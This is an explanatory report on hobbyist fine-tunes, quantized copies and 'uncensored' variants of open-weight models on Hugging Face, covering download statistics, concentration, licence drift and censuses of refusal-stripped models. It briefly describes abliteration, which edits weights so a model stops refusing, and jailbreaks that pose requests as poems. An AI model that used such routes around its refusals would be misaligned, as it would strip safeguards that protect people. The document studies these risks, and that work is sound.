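# Hobbyist fine-tunes on public model hubs and their effect on the risk of open models

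## Hobbyist derivatives, model hubs and marginal risk

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training. A current language model has billions of them, and they determine how it turns a request into an answer. NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep that file on their own servers, so users can only send requests and receive answers.

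"Open" means less for AI models than for software, where open source gives the public the code needed to rebuild the program. Developers usually publish a model's weights but not the data used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition, kept by the Open Source Initiative, and found that none came with the required account of its training data. Hobbyists lose little by this, since they need only the weights to alter a model, but it means that outsiders seldom know what dangerous material the original model learned from.

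People exchange these files on model hubs, public sites where anyone with an account can upload a model and anyone can usually download it. The largest, Hugging Face, has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Many of the models on it are derivatives, which people make by changing a developer's original model and then publish. The term "hobbyist" loosely covers the people who do this, including students, engineers working in the evening and small online collectives. An account page often doesn't show which of these is behind it.

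### Kinds of derivative

| Kind | What its maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on chosen examples | A chat model trained on Icelandic newspapers so that it writes better Icelandic |
| Adapter, often called a LoRA | Trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights as they are | A file that gives a general model the manner of a Victorian letter-writer |
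| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | A blend of a model that is good at code with one that is good at conversation |
| Edited model | Changes selected weights directly, without training | A copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests |
| Quantized copy | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision | A 54-gigabyte model cut to about 14 gigabytes for a gaming computer |

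These operations can be applied one after another. One person merges two fine-tunes, a second quantizes the merge, and a third trains an adapter on top of it, so a model on the hub can be several steps removed from any company. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, lists the largest sources of derivatives as Alibaba's Qwen family, then Google, then Unsloth. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds of other developers' models, and thousands of people start from its copies instead of the developers' own.

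### From the developer to a home computer

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, with more than 13,000 likes in the first month, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, the model's 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, which is more than the graphics card of an ordinary home computer can hold.

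Suppose a hobbyist wants this model to play characters in a fantasy game. She collects a few thousand sample dialogues, rents a powerful machine for a night and trains an adapter on them. She merges the adapter into the weights and uploads the fine-tune under her own account. She needs nobody's approval if the licence allows modified copies, as the permissive licences common in the Qwen family do. But her model still takes up 54 gigabytes, so few of the people who might enjoy it can run it.

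A repackager, an account that converts other people's models into formats that are easy to run, then quantizes the model to 4 bits. This reduces the possible values of each stored weight from about 65,000 to 16, with some shared scaling numbers to limit the error. The model becomes slightly less accurate and shrinks to roughly 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good gaming graphics card. The repackager saves the result in a format such as GGUF, which puts everything into one file, and uploads it under another account name.

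Original developers do little of this work themselves. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub in mid-2026, the Qwen team had published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's own figures. These are counts of files, and the 54 may well account for far more than their share of downloads. Still, someone who wants a particular hobbyist's fine-tune in a size that fits a home machine will generally get it from a third party. The fine-tuner and the repackager need not know each other. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the security firm 10a Labs of models on the hub with their refusals removed, describes makers and repackagers as mostly separate populations. The repackagers took models from public pages without visible coordination, and some worked through requests from users.

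The last step, downloading and running the model, is the easiest. *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) describes hobbyists who download a model from a registry such as Hugging Face and run it with an inference engine such as Ollama, which loads the weights and produces the answers. Once downloaded, the model needs no internet connection.

### Base models, safety-tuned models and uncensored variants

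Discussions of open models often conflate three kinds of model that behave quite differently. A base model has had only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to continue text, and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. A safety-tuned model, usually the developer's own chat version, has been trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. An uncensored variant is a derivative that someone has deliberately altered so that it seldom refuses.

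Given a request for an email that impersonates a bank and asks for the recipient's password, a base model may write the email, or it may continue with more requests of the same kind, because such a line often appears in a list. The safety-tuned model will normally decline, while the uncensored variant will write the email.

Safety tuning does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. NPR notes that users can get past the refusals of popular chatbots with clever wording, such as posing a request as a poem, and that the same chatbots annoy people by refusing innocent questions. Researchers therefore measure a model's compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers. Uncensored variants are designed to have a high compliance rate.

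One way to make such a variant is abliteration, which means editing a model's weights, without retraining, so that it stops refusing. Other ways include fine-tuning and merging. 10a Labs uses "uncensoring" only for intentional changes to the refusals inside the weights, not to the separate filters that a company may run around its service. Models can also end up refusing little without an intentional change of this kind. A hobbyist who turns a base model into a chat model using ordinary conversations that contain no refusals may get a model that answers nearly everything, even though there were no trained refusals to remove. A role-play fine-tune of a safety-tuned model can lose some of its refusals as a side effect. Most fine-tunes, like the Icelandic one in the table, have no purpose connected with refusals.

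Removing refusals also doesn't teach a model anything. If the original never learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure, the uncensored variant will attempt an answer and get it wrong. Some developers are trying to use this by leaving material on biological weapons out of the training data. Early research mentioned by NPR suggests that this can reduce how often a model gives harmful information, even if someone later removes its refusals. A high compliance rate is therefore evidence that a model will answer, but a separate test is needed to tell whether its answers are correct.

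### Why these copies escape oversight

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what people ask. It can screen requests, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user overnight or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this with a copy stored on someone else's computer. NPR reports that the developers of open-weight models cannot monitor what users ask a model that runs locally, and for the same reason outsiders find it hard to form a full picture of how people use these models. A hub's operators can count downloads, but they learn little from the count about who downloaded a file or what happened afterwards.

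Recalling a model is harder still. Hugging Face can take down a page or limit access to it, and Alibaba could delete its own release, but neither can delete the copies that people already have. Some of those copies are public, and 10a Labs found that repackaged versions stay up on other accounts, in other formats and on other registries after the original upload is removed. In the fantasy-game example, the repackager's version would still be available if the hobbyist deleted her model.

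The gap in oversight is widest when people run hobbyist derivatives at home. Some people instead use them through a website or paid service, whose operator can keep records and refuse customers much as OpenAI can, but may choose not to.

### From role-play communities to three million models

By 2022, before most of the public had used a language model, small online communities were fine-tuning open models of a few billion parameters for character chat and interactive fiction, partly because commercial role-play services had begun to filter sexual and violent material. Few people could run these models at home. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a much stronger model, to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights had leaked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the local-model movement to March 2023, when Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program meant to run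 LLaMA at 4-bit precision on a MacBook. Gerganov's notes described it as "hacked in an evening". Willison had the 7-billion-parameter version working on a laptop that night and the 13-billion one by the next morning. Meta's own software had required Nvidia hardware. The model hub Hugging Face has since grown quickly, from 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026) to more than 18 million users and 3 million models by September 2026 (Huang, 2026). *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the post by Nvidia's chief executive that gave the later figures, announced an agreement to buy the platform for $12.93 billion.

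The platform gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to its autumn figures as reported by 凤凰网, but a repository can hold a model, a dataset or a demonstration app. In September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, so a rising count no longer means a matching rise in the number of people contributing. The number of derivatives of a single model family also depends on the counting method. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model with the Qwen tag is included; the autumn figure is above 170,000. Most uploads belong to the long tail of models with few downloads each.

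### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with the alternatives open to them. Suppose a town has three hardware shops that sell crowbars, a fourth opens, and the police later catch a burglar with a crowbar from the new shop. If the burglar would otherwise have bought one from another shop, the new shop hasn't added a burglary. It makes a difference only if it supplies people who would not otherwise have got a crowbar, for example by selling to people the other shops turn away or by opening when they are shut. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since a useful tool that everybody already had adds none.

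The marginal risk of a hobbyist derivative depends largely on which alternatives it is compared with. A swindler who uses an uncensored variant to write fake bank emails might otherwise have spent more time with a search engine or persuaded a commercial chatbot to help. Uncensored variants as a group may add considerable risk compared with commercial chatbots alone, even if one more upload adds almost none because the hub already has dozens of similar variants. The developer's earlier decision to release the original weights carries a separate risk.

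The marginal risk of a hobbyist variant is the risk it adds beyond what the same user could do with the original model, since a user with enough skill could remove the refusals without help. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once needed a senior data scientist and that now anybody with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. If he is right, a ready-made variant saves a determined user less work than it did three years ago, so its marginal risk for that user has fallen. But many casual users would never alter a model themselves, however easy it became, though they will download one that somebody else has altered, and easier tools make more of these models available to them.

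How the two effects balance is an empirical question. The answer depends on who makes and runs these derivatives, and on whether uncensored variants are used more than the safety-tuned models they come from or only get more attention. It also depends on whether people who have used a hobbyist's derivative, for harm or for good work, could have done the same with the original model.

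## Download records for the whole of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own logs are the fullest record of what people download from the hub. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained weekly download counts for its public models from June 2020 to August 2025, covering about 2.2 billion downloads. They added information on each model's size, maker, licence and the models it was derived from. Outsiders can't reconstruct this history, because the hub publishes a model's download count only for the past 30 days.

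### The long tail

The hub held 1.88 million models when the study was done. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, since numbers that small often come from automatic processes or the maker's own use. The remaining 851,000 models, fewer than half, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For closer study, they selected the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of the 265 weeks. Paid annotators recorded details about these models that the hub's own labels often lack.

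| Group | Models | Share of all models | Share of downloads | Average downloads per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weekly top 200 at least once | 2,875 | 0.15% | 49.6% | about 380,000 |
| Other models with at least 200 downloads | about 848,000 | 45% | 48.0% | about 1,200 |
| Fewer than 200 downloads | about 1.03 million | 55% | 2.4% | about 50 |

(The averages follow from the paper's totals.)

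The bottom row holds a million models with about fifty downloads each, and some of those downloads may be the maker's own. The middle row had almost as many downloads as the top one. A hobbyist's model with a thousand downloads is far from popular, but hundreds of thousands of models have roughly that many, and together they had nearly half of all downloads.

Summaries of the study tend to leave out this middle group. In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the hub. But the paper gives that figure for all 2,875 models, so Hugging Face probably mistook 200 models per week for 200 models altogether.

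The number of uploads of a given kind of model is therefore a poor guide to how many people use it. Ten thousand new models could have ten million downloads in total or half a million, depending on where they fall in the table. A model with few downloads can still be dangerous, since one capable and malicious user is enough to cause some harms.

### How the corrections change the picture

Longpre and colleagues first correct for duplicates by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. Raw counts measure file retrievals, and a company's test server may fetch the same model hundreds of times in a day.

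Raw download counts are much higher than de-duplicated ones. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models. The top model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total, so the whole sample had about 2.8 billion. If these are the hub's public 30-day counts, as seems likely, one month of raw downloads exceeded five years of de-duplicated ones. Growth can explain only part of that gap. De-duplication also leaves in some machine traffic, so a server that fetches a model once a day still adds 365 downloads a year.

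That is one reason for the second correction, a limit on age. Software that nobody has updated keeps downloading old models. The paper's example is vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers' routine tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small and largely disused model. For most of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Older models that sort text or match pictures to captions would otherwise crowd the rankings for recent years. Under the limit, the most downloaded model among those released between August 2024 and August 2025 is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 2.8%.

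An age limit also excludes real use of older models. To test how much this matters, Longpre and colleagues repeat the analysis in the 2026 revision of the paper with no limit and with a shorter limit of six months. Under the shorter limit, they find the same broad trends, but more pronounced. The loss is probably modest for hobbyist derivatives, since engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

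The third correction concerns who gets credit for a download. Suppose a repackager quantizes a DeepSeek model and 100,000 people download the smaller copy. Those downloads can count for the repackager, who published the file, or for DeepSeek, which trained the model. Longpre and colleagues count downloads both ways. To credit the original, they follow the recorded links from each derivative to its parent until they reach a model with no known parent. If a merge lists several parents, they follow the first, and if a derivative lists none, its uploader keeps the credit.

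Crediting downloads to the original model instead of the uploader can reverse a ranking. By uploader, the largest publisher of recent models is the repackager lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. Crediting the originals moves many of those downloads to the companies that trained the models.

Neither method isolates what hobbyists add. Counting downloads by uploader treats a smaller copy of a company's model as a community product, even if it still refuses the same requests. If downloads are counted by original model instead, the company is credited with fine-tunes that behave quite differently from its own release. The totals don't separate derivatives that change a model's behaviour from those that only change its format, which would be necessary to estimate the hobbyists' contribution.

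### What a download leaves out

Longpre and colleagues describe downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and warn against reading them as measures of deployment, revenue or social impact. If one person downloads a role-play model, tries it for five minutes and deletes it, and another downloads the same model and runs a website on it with 50,000 customers, the logs count one download for each. They don't record whether a person kept the model, how often it ran or what it was used for.

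The download count leaves out copies that people get outside the hub, such as from another registry or a friend's hard drive.

The records also omit models that were no longer public when the researchers collected the data. If the hub removed a model for abuse in 2024, or its maker got worried and hid it, all its earlier downloads are missing. Derivatives that caused trouble were presumably more likely than others to be removed or hidden, so the records may understate the use of the models of most concern, by an unknown amount.

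Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, as an alternative to download records. They rejected it as a general measure because its users and selection of models are limited. It also leans towards models that people can't reach through another online service. Downloads remain the best long-term record for the hub as a whole.

### Who publishes the models people download

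Company models have lost their majority. Among the 2,875 popular models, the publishers' shares of downloads moved as follows.

| Publisher | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
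| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Unaffiliated users' share of downloads rose from about 17% to 39%, which people often quote as evidence that hobbyists now rival the laboratories. Most of the rise had happened by 2023, and image models explain much of it. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and thousands of people began making adapters for particular artistic styles. Image generation went from 0.3% of these downloads to 27.9% in 2023. Text generation fell from 21.0% to 11.0% over the same period, and had recovered only to 20.3% by 2025.

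A few accounts also received a large share of the downloads. Across all models and years, with the age limit applied, unaffiliated users had 38.7% of downloads. Two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, had about a quarter of that share, or 10.0% of all downloads. Bingsu's best-known upload, the most downloaded model on this measure, is a set of small detectors that find faces and hands in generated pictures so that another program can touch them up. The detectors are a hobbyist's work, but they have no refusals to remove.

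About a fifth of downloads in the 2025 sample were of text-generation models, so hobbyist chat models could account for at most roughly that share, plus some portion of the 10.6% whose function the annotators could not establish. Their true share must be well below this limit, because the fifth also includes companies' own text models. The limit applies only to the most popular models, however, and hobbyist text models may be more common among models of middling popularity.

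Three groups that repackage models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. They prepare files for, respectively, the desktop program LM Studio, the image tool ComfyUI, and Apple's MLX library for running models on Macs. An application that offers users a ready list of models can send many downloads to one account, so these downloads may reflect which models an application lists as much as what users deliberately chose.

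The largest groups mostly repackage well-known original models, so their 22% mainly measures access to those originals on cheap hardware. The smaller repackagers who convert hobbyists' fine-tunes are spread across the rest of the count.

### Kinds of derivation and family trees

Over the whole period, fine-tuned models had 21% of downloads, the largest share among popular models derived from others. Models further trained on large amounts of general text had 16%, and quantized models had 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from their starting point. These shares are approximate. The chart in the 2026 revision shows about 14% for the main branch of fine-tuning, but its caption still gives 21%.

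The derivatives also include companies' work on their own models. When a developer trains a base model and then turns it into a chat assistant, the study counts the assistant as a derivative, so the 21% figure does not measure hobbyist fine-tuning.

In the same sample, quantized models, which need less memory to run, rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Adapters and similar lightweight methods, which reduce the computing power needed to alter a model, rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, while merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

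In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) study the supply of models on the hub. They collected the labels and documentation of 1.86 million models and used the recorded links between them to draw family trees, each with an original model at the root and its derivatives below.

One example from Laufer and colleagues is a language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's release: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, and one of those accounted for far more of the tree than the other. Laufer and colleagues find in general that quantized copies and adapters are much less likely than fine-tunes to become the parents of further models, as people build on a fine-tune and then make quantized copies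 of it to run.

Some lineages reach nearly 40 generations. A derivative that far down may carry changes from dozens of people, and the last of them may know little about what the earliest did.

The researchers also compared the labels of related models, such as their languages, tasks and licences. Two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This is because hobbyists tend to make the same kinds of change, whereas random changes would leave each fine-tune closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune. For example, original models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English.

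These trees contain only the relationships that uploaders recorded. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same dataset and finds 3.02 million recorded links of all kinds. Links from parents labelled for text generation included 22,928 for fine-tunes, 11,594 for merges and 10,487 for quantized copies. The last number looks far too low, since Hugging Face counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models alone a year later. Growth accounts for some of the gap, but missing labels probably account for much of it. The number for merges is inflated because each merge produces a link for every parent. Even so, merging looks much more popular with people who make text models than with those who download from the hub.

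### Licences and documentation down the tree

A licence is one of the few ways a developer can influence a model after release. For instance, Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms.

Derivatives often lose such terms. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones. Derivatives that drop the Gemma licence most often carry Apache 2.0 or MIT instead, neither of which has comparable limits on use. Hobbyists generally have no right to relax the original terms, so many of the new licences may have no legal force. But someone who finds the derivative first may never learn that the restrictions exist.

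Laufer and colleagues suggest that the community's preference for openness outweighs its fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern. Apache 2.0, MIT and other permissive licences make up more than 60% of licences reported on the hub, so an uploader who picks a familiar option from the list will usually choose a permissive one. The data fit both explanations. In either case, 85% of the links show no change in licence, so the original terms still appear on most derivatives.

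Derivatives also tend to have thinner documentation than their parents. A model card is the page where a maker explains a model's purpose, training and risks. About a third of models have no card. When a parent and its derivative both have one, the parent's is about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated.

Sparse documentation hardly matters for a harmless style adapter. It matters more when a fine-tune has lost some of its refusals by accident, because users are unlikely to learn this from a short automatic card. It also limits research, since anyone sorting derivatives by purpose, including those counting uncensored variants, has to rely heavily on names, labels and cards that many makers never filled in properly.

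### Concentration since 2025

Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one developer had every download, H would be 1. With equal shares, it would be 0.1 for ten developers and 0.001 for a thousand. Because shares are squared, H depends mainly on the developers with the largest shares, so the researchers also use the Gini coefficient, which reflects the whole distribution and runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1.

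Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top hundred developers for over 90%. Concentration then fell steeply. The share of developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of derivatives were credited to the original models wherever the two were linked. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen moved ahead of other developers, together taking 14% of downloads of recent models.

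According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, about 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads by August 2026, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. An earlier study had put the share of models below 200 downloads at 55% a year before. The two studies must be counting differently, so the jump is not evidence of a trend. The hub grew only from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and August 2026. If 55% had been below 200 downloads in January and every model added since had stayed there, the share would have reached only about 63%.

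Other recent snapshots use raw download counts. In Friedman's sample, the top ten models had 24.8% of downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%. According to a Hugging Face blog post, the fifty most downloaded accounts had 80.22% of the hub's total. Much of this concentration comes from small, old models that software downloads automatically, so these rankings show little about which new models people are choosing. The AI Wire reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by mid-August, and that models with under a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads.

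*The ATOM Report* (2026), from a project that tracks the adoption of open models, also uses the hub's public data. It compares each model with others of similar size, which removes some of the advantage that small models get from being more numerous. Hugging Face cites its finding that, among the ten leading models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times the downloads of the median model above 100 billion. So interest in very large models is greater than raw totals suggest, although few hobbyists can run or alter one at home.

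The clearest sign that downloads remain concentrated is the popularity of a few model families, especially Chinese ones. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) applied the one-year limit to public counts for 2025 and found that over 45% of downloads were of Chinese models. Longpre and colleagues had put China's share at 17.1% for the year to August, with unaffiliated users and international groups listed separately. The gap probably has more to do with who gets credit for repackaged copies than with a sudden change in users' preferences.

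Alibaba said its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune, compared with Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba also claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted that summer, so its figures are best kept separate from the hub's.

Hugging Face's own count of derivatives is more reliable. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026. The hub was gaining roughly 2,500 models a day, so Qwen derivatives made up about 8% of the additions, compared with 5% of all the models already there. Hobbyists were still converging on the same base models in 2026. It is less certain whether downloads were converging too, because none of the 2026 figures is both de-duplicated and restricted by the age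 limit.

As a growing share of derivatives starts from one model family, what its developer included in or left out of the training data affects a larger share of the models hobbyists publish.

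## Counts of uncensored models and their makers

Hugging Face does not require uploaders to declare that a model no longer refuses requests, and testing every model would take years, so researchers infer what a model does from its name, tags, description and recorded parent models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that installing each of the 700,000 models on the hub in June 2024 would take at least ten minutes, or about thirteen years in total on one machine.

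Three groups have counted uncensored models in this way. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports 8,608, Lin and colleagues found 11,598, and 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories, of which 3,471 were originals. The totals differ more because of what each group counted than because of growth in the number of models.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload dates | Up to 9 September 2025 | March 2022 to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
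| Source of candidates | 18 search terms | 15 search terms, 41 names of well-known models, a directory and some applications | 55 search terms and all uploads by 15 prolific makers |
| Sorting | Fixed rules that kept text generators | A neural network that used each model's parents and training data | One pass by GPT-5 |
| Meaning of "uncensored" | Has a label that suggests weakened refusals | Lacks safeguards, whether someone removed them or never added them | Someone removed the refusals on purpose |
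| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Repackaged copies | More than half, judging by file format | 8,647 | 8,164 |

### How the researchers found and checked the models

Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for 18 terms. Most of them, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", suggest that a model lacks refusals. The list also includes "roleplay", although a model can be trained for roleplay without losing its refusals. Sokhansanj then dropped image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text, and kept the doubtful cases. The remaining 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4% of the hub.

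Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models on harmful requests, and most complied far more often than unmodified models. This shows that an explicit label usually reflects a difference in behavior. But 18 of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test can't show how many of the models found by searching for "roleplay" belong in the count. The code is public, so anyone who objects to a search term can remove it and count again.

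Lin and colleagues also began mainly with searches, which gave them 17,104 candidates, but then used family relationships to sort them. Suppose a model's card doesn't mention refusals, but it names a parent that is already known to be uncensored and a training dataset full of abuse. A person who read all three pages would guess that the model is uncensored too. The researchers trained a neural network to make the same kind of guess. They turned the card of each model and dataset into a list of several thousand numbers, and the network combined the lists of related items:

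h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for u, a relative of the model v, W is a grid of numbers that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight the network gives to u. The sum, h′ᵥ, describes the model using information from its relatives. A final step converts h′ᵥ into a probability that the model is uncensored.

On 2,436 models whose status the researchers had already settled, the network was right 98.9% of the time. A plain keyword match was right only 74% of the time, so any census that relies on keywords alone should be treated with caution. The network is probably less accurate across the whole hub, where many models have little documentation and are harder to classify. The uncensored half of the test set came from a directory of such models and from models tagged "uncensored", while the censored half came from organisations that described their safety training. One of the network's odder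 mistakes was to mark one of Meta's small Llama models as uncensored because its card warned about the risks of its output, although Meta had trained it for safety.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored and reported that all of them were. A perfect score on a simple random sample of that size would put the error rate below about 4%, but this sample has a different mix from the full list because the researchers drew 12 models made by each of four methods and added those models' parents. The result is good evidence that the network usually works, but it doesn't measure how often it fails.

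10a Labs searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and collected 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then classified each one as an original, a repackaged copy, a merge, a harmful dataset or a false hit, and rejected 30% as false hits. At the same rate, about 2,600 of the 8,608 entries on Sokhansanj's list would be false hits, but this is only a rough indication because the two searches used very different terms.

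The main weakness of 10a Labs' census is that nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement. The firm measured neither precision, the share of models classed as uncensored that are, nor recall, the share of uncensored models that the classifier catches. Judging a model from a two-line description is harder than judging a written answer, a task on which GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied in 299 of 300 samples. For 21% of the originals, there is also no information about how their makers altered them. The total of 12,360 could be too high or too low, and there is no good basis for an error margin.

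### Why the totals differ

Repackaged copies make up most of every total. They are 75% of Lin and colleagues' models and 66% of 10a Labs' repositories. Sokhansanj doesn't separate them, but 53.5% of the repositories in that count contain files in GGUF, the format repackagers commonly use. Without the copies, Lin and colleagues have about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs has 4,018 originals and merges from a period that ended eight months later.

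Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition than 10a Labs. They count any model without proper safeguards, so their list includes base models and some chat models released by their original developers. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are original releases by the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. These models may well answer harmful requests, but hobbyists didn't make them, and 10a Labs' definition excludes them.

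The two studies' counts of variants are broadly compatible, despite their very different totals. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 originals a month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, when an automated tool had become available. At 89 a month, the firm would have counted roughly 1,600 by July 2025, when Lin and colleagues counted 2,950. Models from before 2024, merges and developers' own releases could plausibly make up the other 1,350.

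The best available count of separately made uncensored variants is 10a Labs' 3,471 as of March 2026, or about 4,000 with merges. That was less than 0.2% of the models on the hub. 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so it may have counted a model twice if its maker uploaded it twice.

NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on the hub in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026), in the news report *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with one popular tool in July.

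Neither figure means that the supply has shrunk since 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories. Uploads were running at about a thousand a month in early 2026, and the news reports count only models with particular labels, which many uploaders don't use. For example, only 17% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had the hub's "Not For All Audiences" warning. NPR and Stokel-Walker also seem to have searched differently, since three labels in July produced barely more models than one label in May. NPR's tenfold increase is more informative because it follows a single label, though part of it may come from a change in vocabulary, since a maker who would have written "uncensored" in 2023 might write "abliterated" now.

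### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had made an uncensored model. Of these, 61%, or about 640 accounts, published only one. Another 22 accounts made 31% of all originals, an average of nearly fifty each. The remaining 390 or so published four or five apiece. Some of the busiest makers work fast enough to suggest a largely automatic process. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

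At least 1,011 accounts repackaged uncensored models. About 24% of the makers also repackaged models, so the two groups together total roughly 1,800 accounts. Repackaging is much more concentrated than making. Three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest alone produced 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has had some 3,000 discussions with users about what to convert. The next largest, with 11%, chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Its page has since disappeared from the hub.

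The third account, which made 4% of the copies, seems to have no special interest in uncensored models. It has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. 10a Labs estimates that 6% of the account's output is uncensored, but the 364 copies in the census are only about 1.4% of 26,000, so the firm's estimates of how much each repackager specialises should be treated with some caution. The account also says it belongs to the same team as the largest one, which would mean that one team made 40% of the copies.

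Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but this figure depends heavily on one maker. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of that maker's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two. Repackagers evidently don't convert every model, and many models from one-time makers may have no copies.

Sokhansanj measures concentration by downloads instead. The results section gives the top five accounts 60.6% of downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. The abstract, however, attributes over 60% to the top 5% of providers. That must be wrong, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and the top 65 can't have a smaller share than the top twenty. Downloads are far more concentrated than the abstract suggests, since five accounts are only 0.4% of the total. 10a Labs, citing an earlier version of the paper, repeats the 5% figure and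 also applies it to models rather than downloads, stating that 5% of producers account for 60% of uncensored models.

Sokhansanj suggests that downloads are concentrated because making a reliable uncensored model takes expertise, and users go to people with a reputation for it. Reputation probably matters, but the leading account, with 21.5% of the downloads, is a repackager, so its position shows where people go for a file that will run on their computer. This degree of concentration is also not unusual on Hugging Face, where fifty accounts have about 80% of all downloads.

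10a Labs argues that, because of this concentration, action affecting a few repackagers would alter the supply more than the same action against hundreds of makers. This is true of the copies that exist today, but it is less clear for the future, since converting a model takes little skill and another account could take over the work.

The figure of 1,055 makers is a count of accounts, and the number of people behind them could be somewhat higher or lower. Sokhansanj judges from the names that most accounts belong to individuals or small teams, and treats the largest as a single contributor, but 10a Labs reports that this account calls itself a team. One person can also have several accounts.

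### Sizes and families

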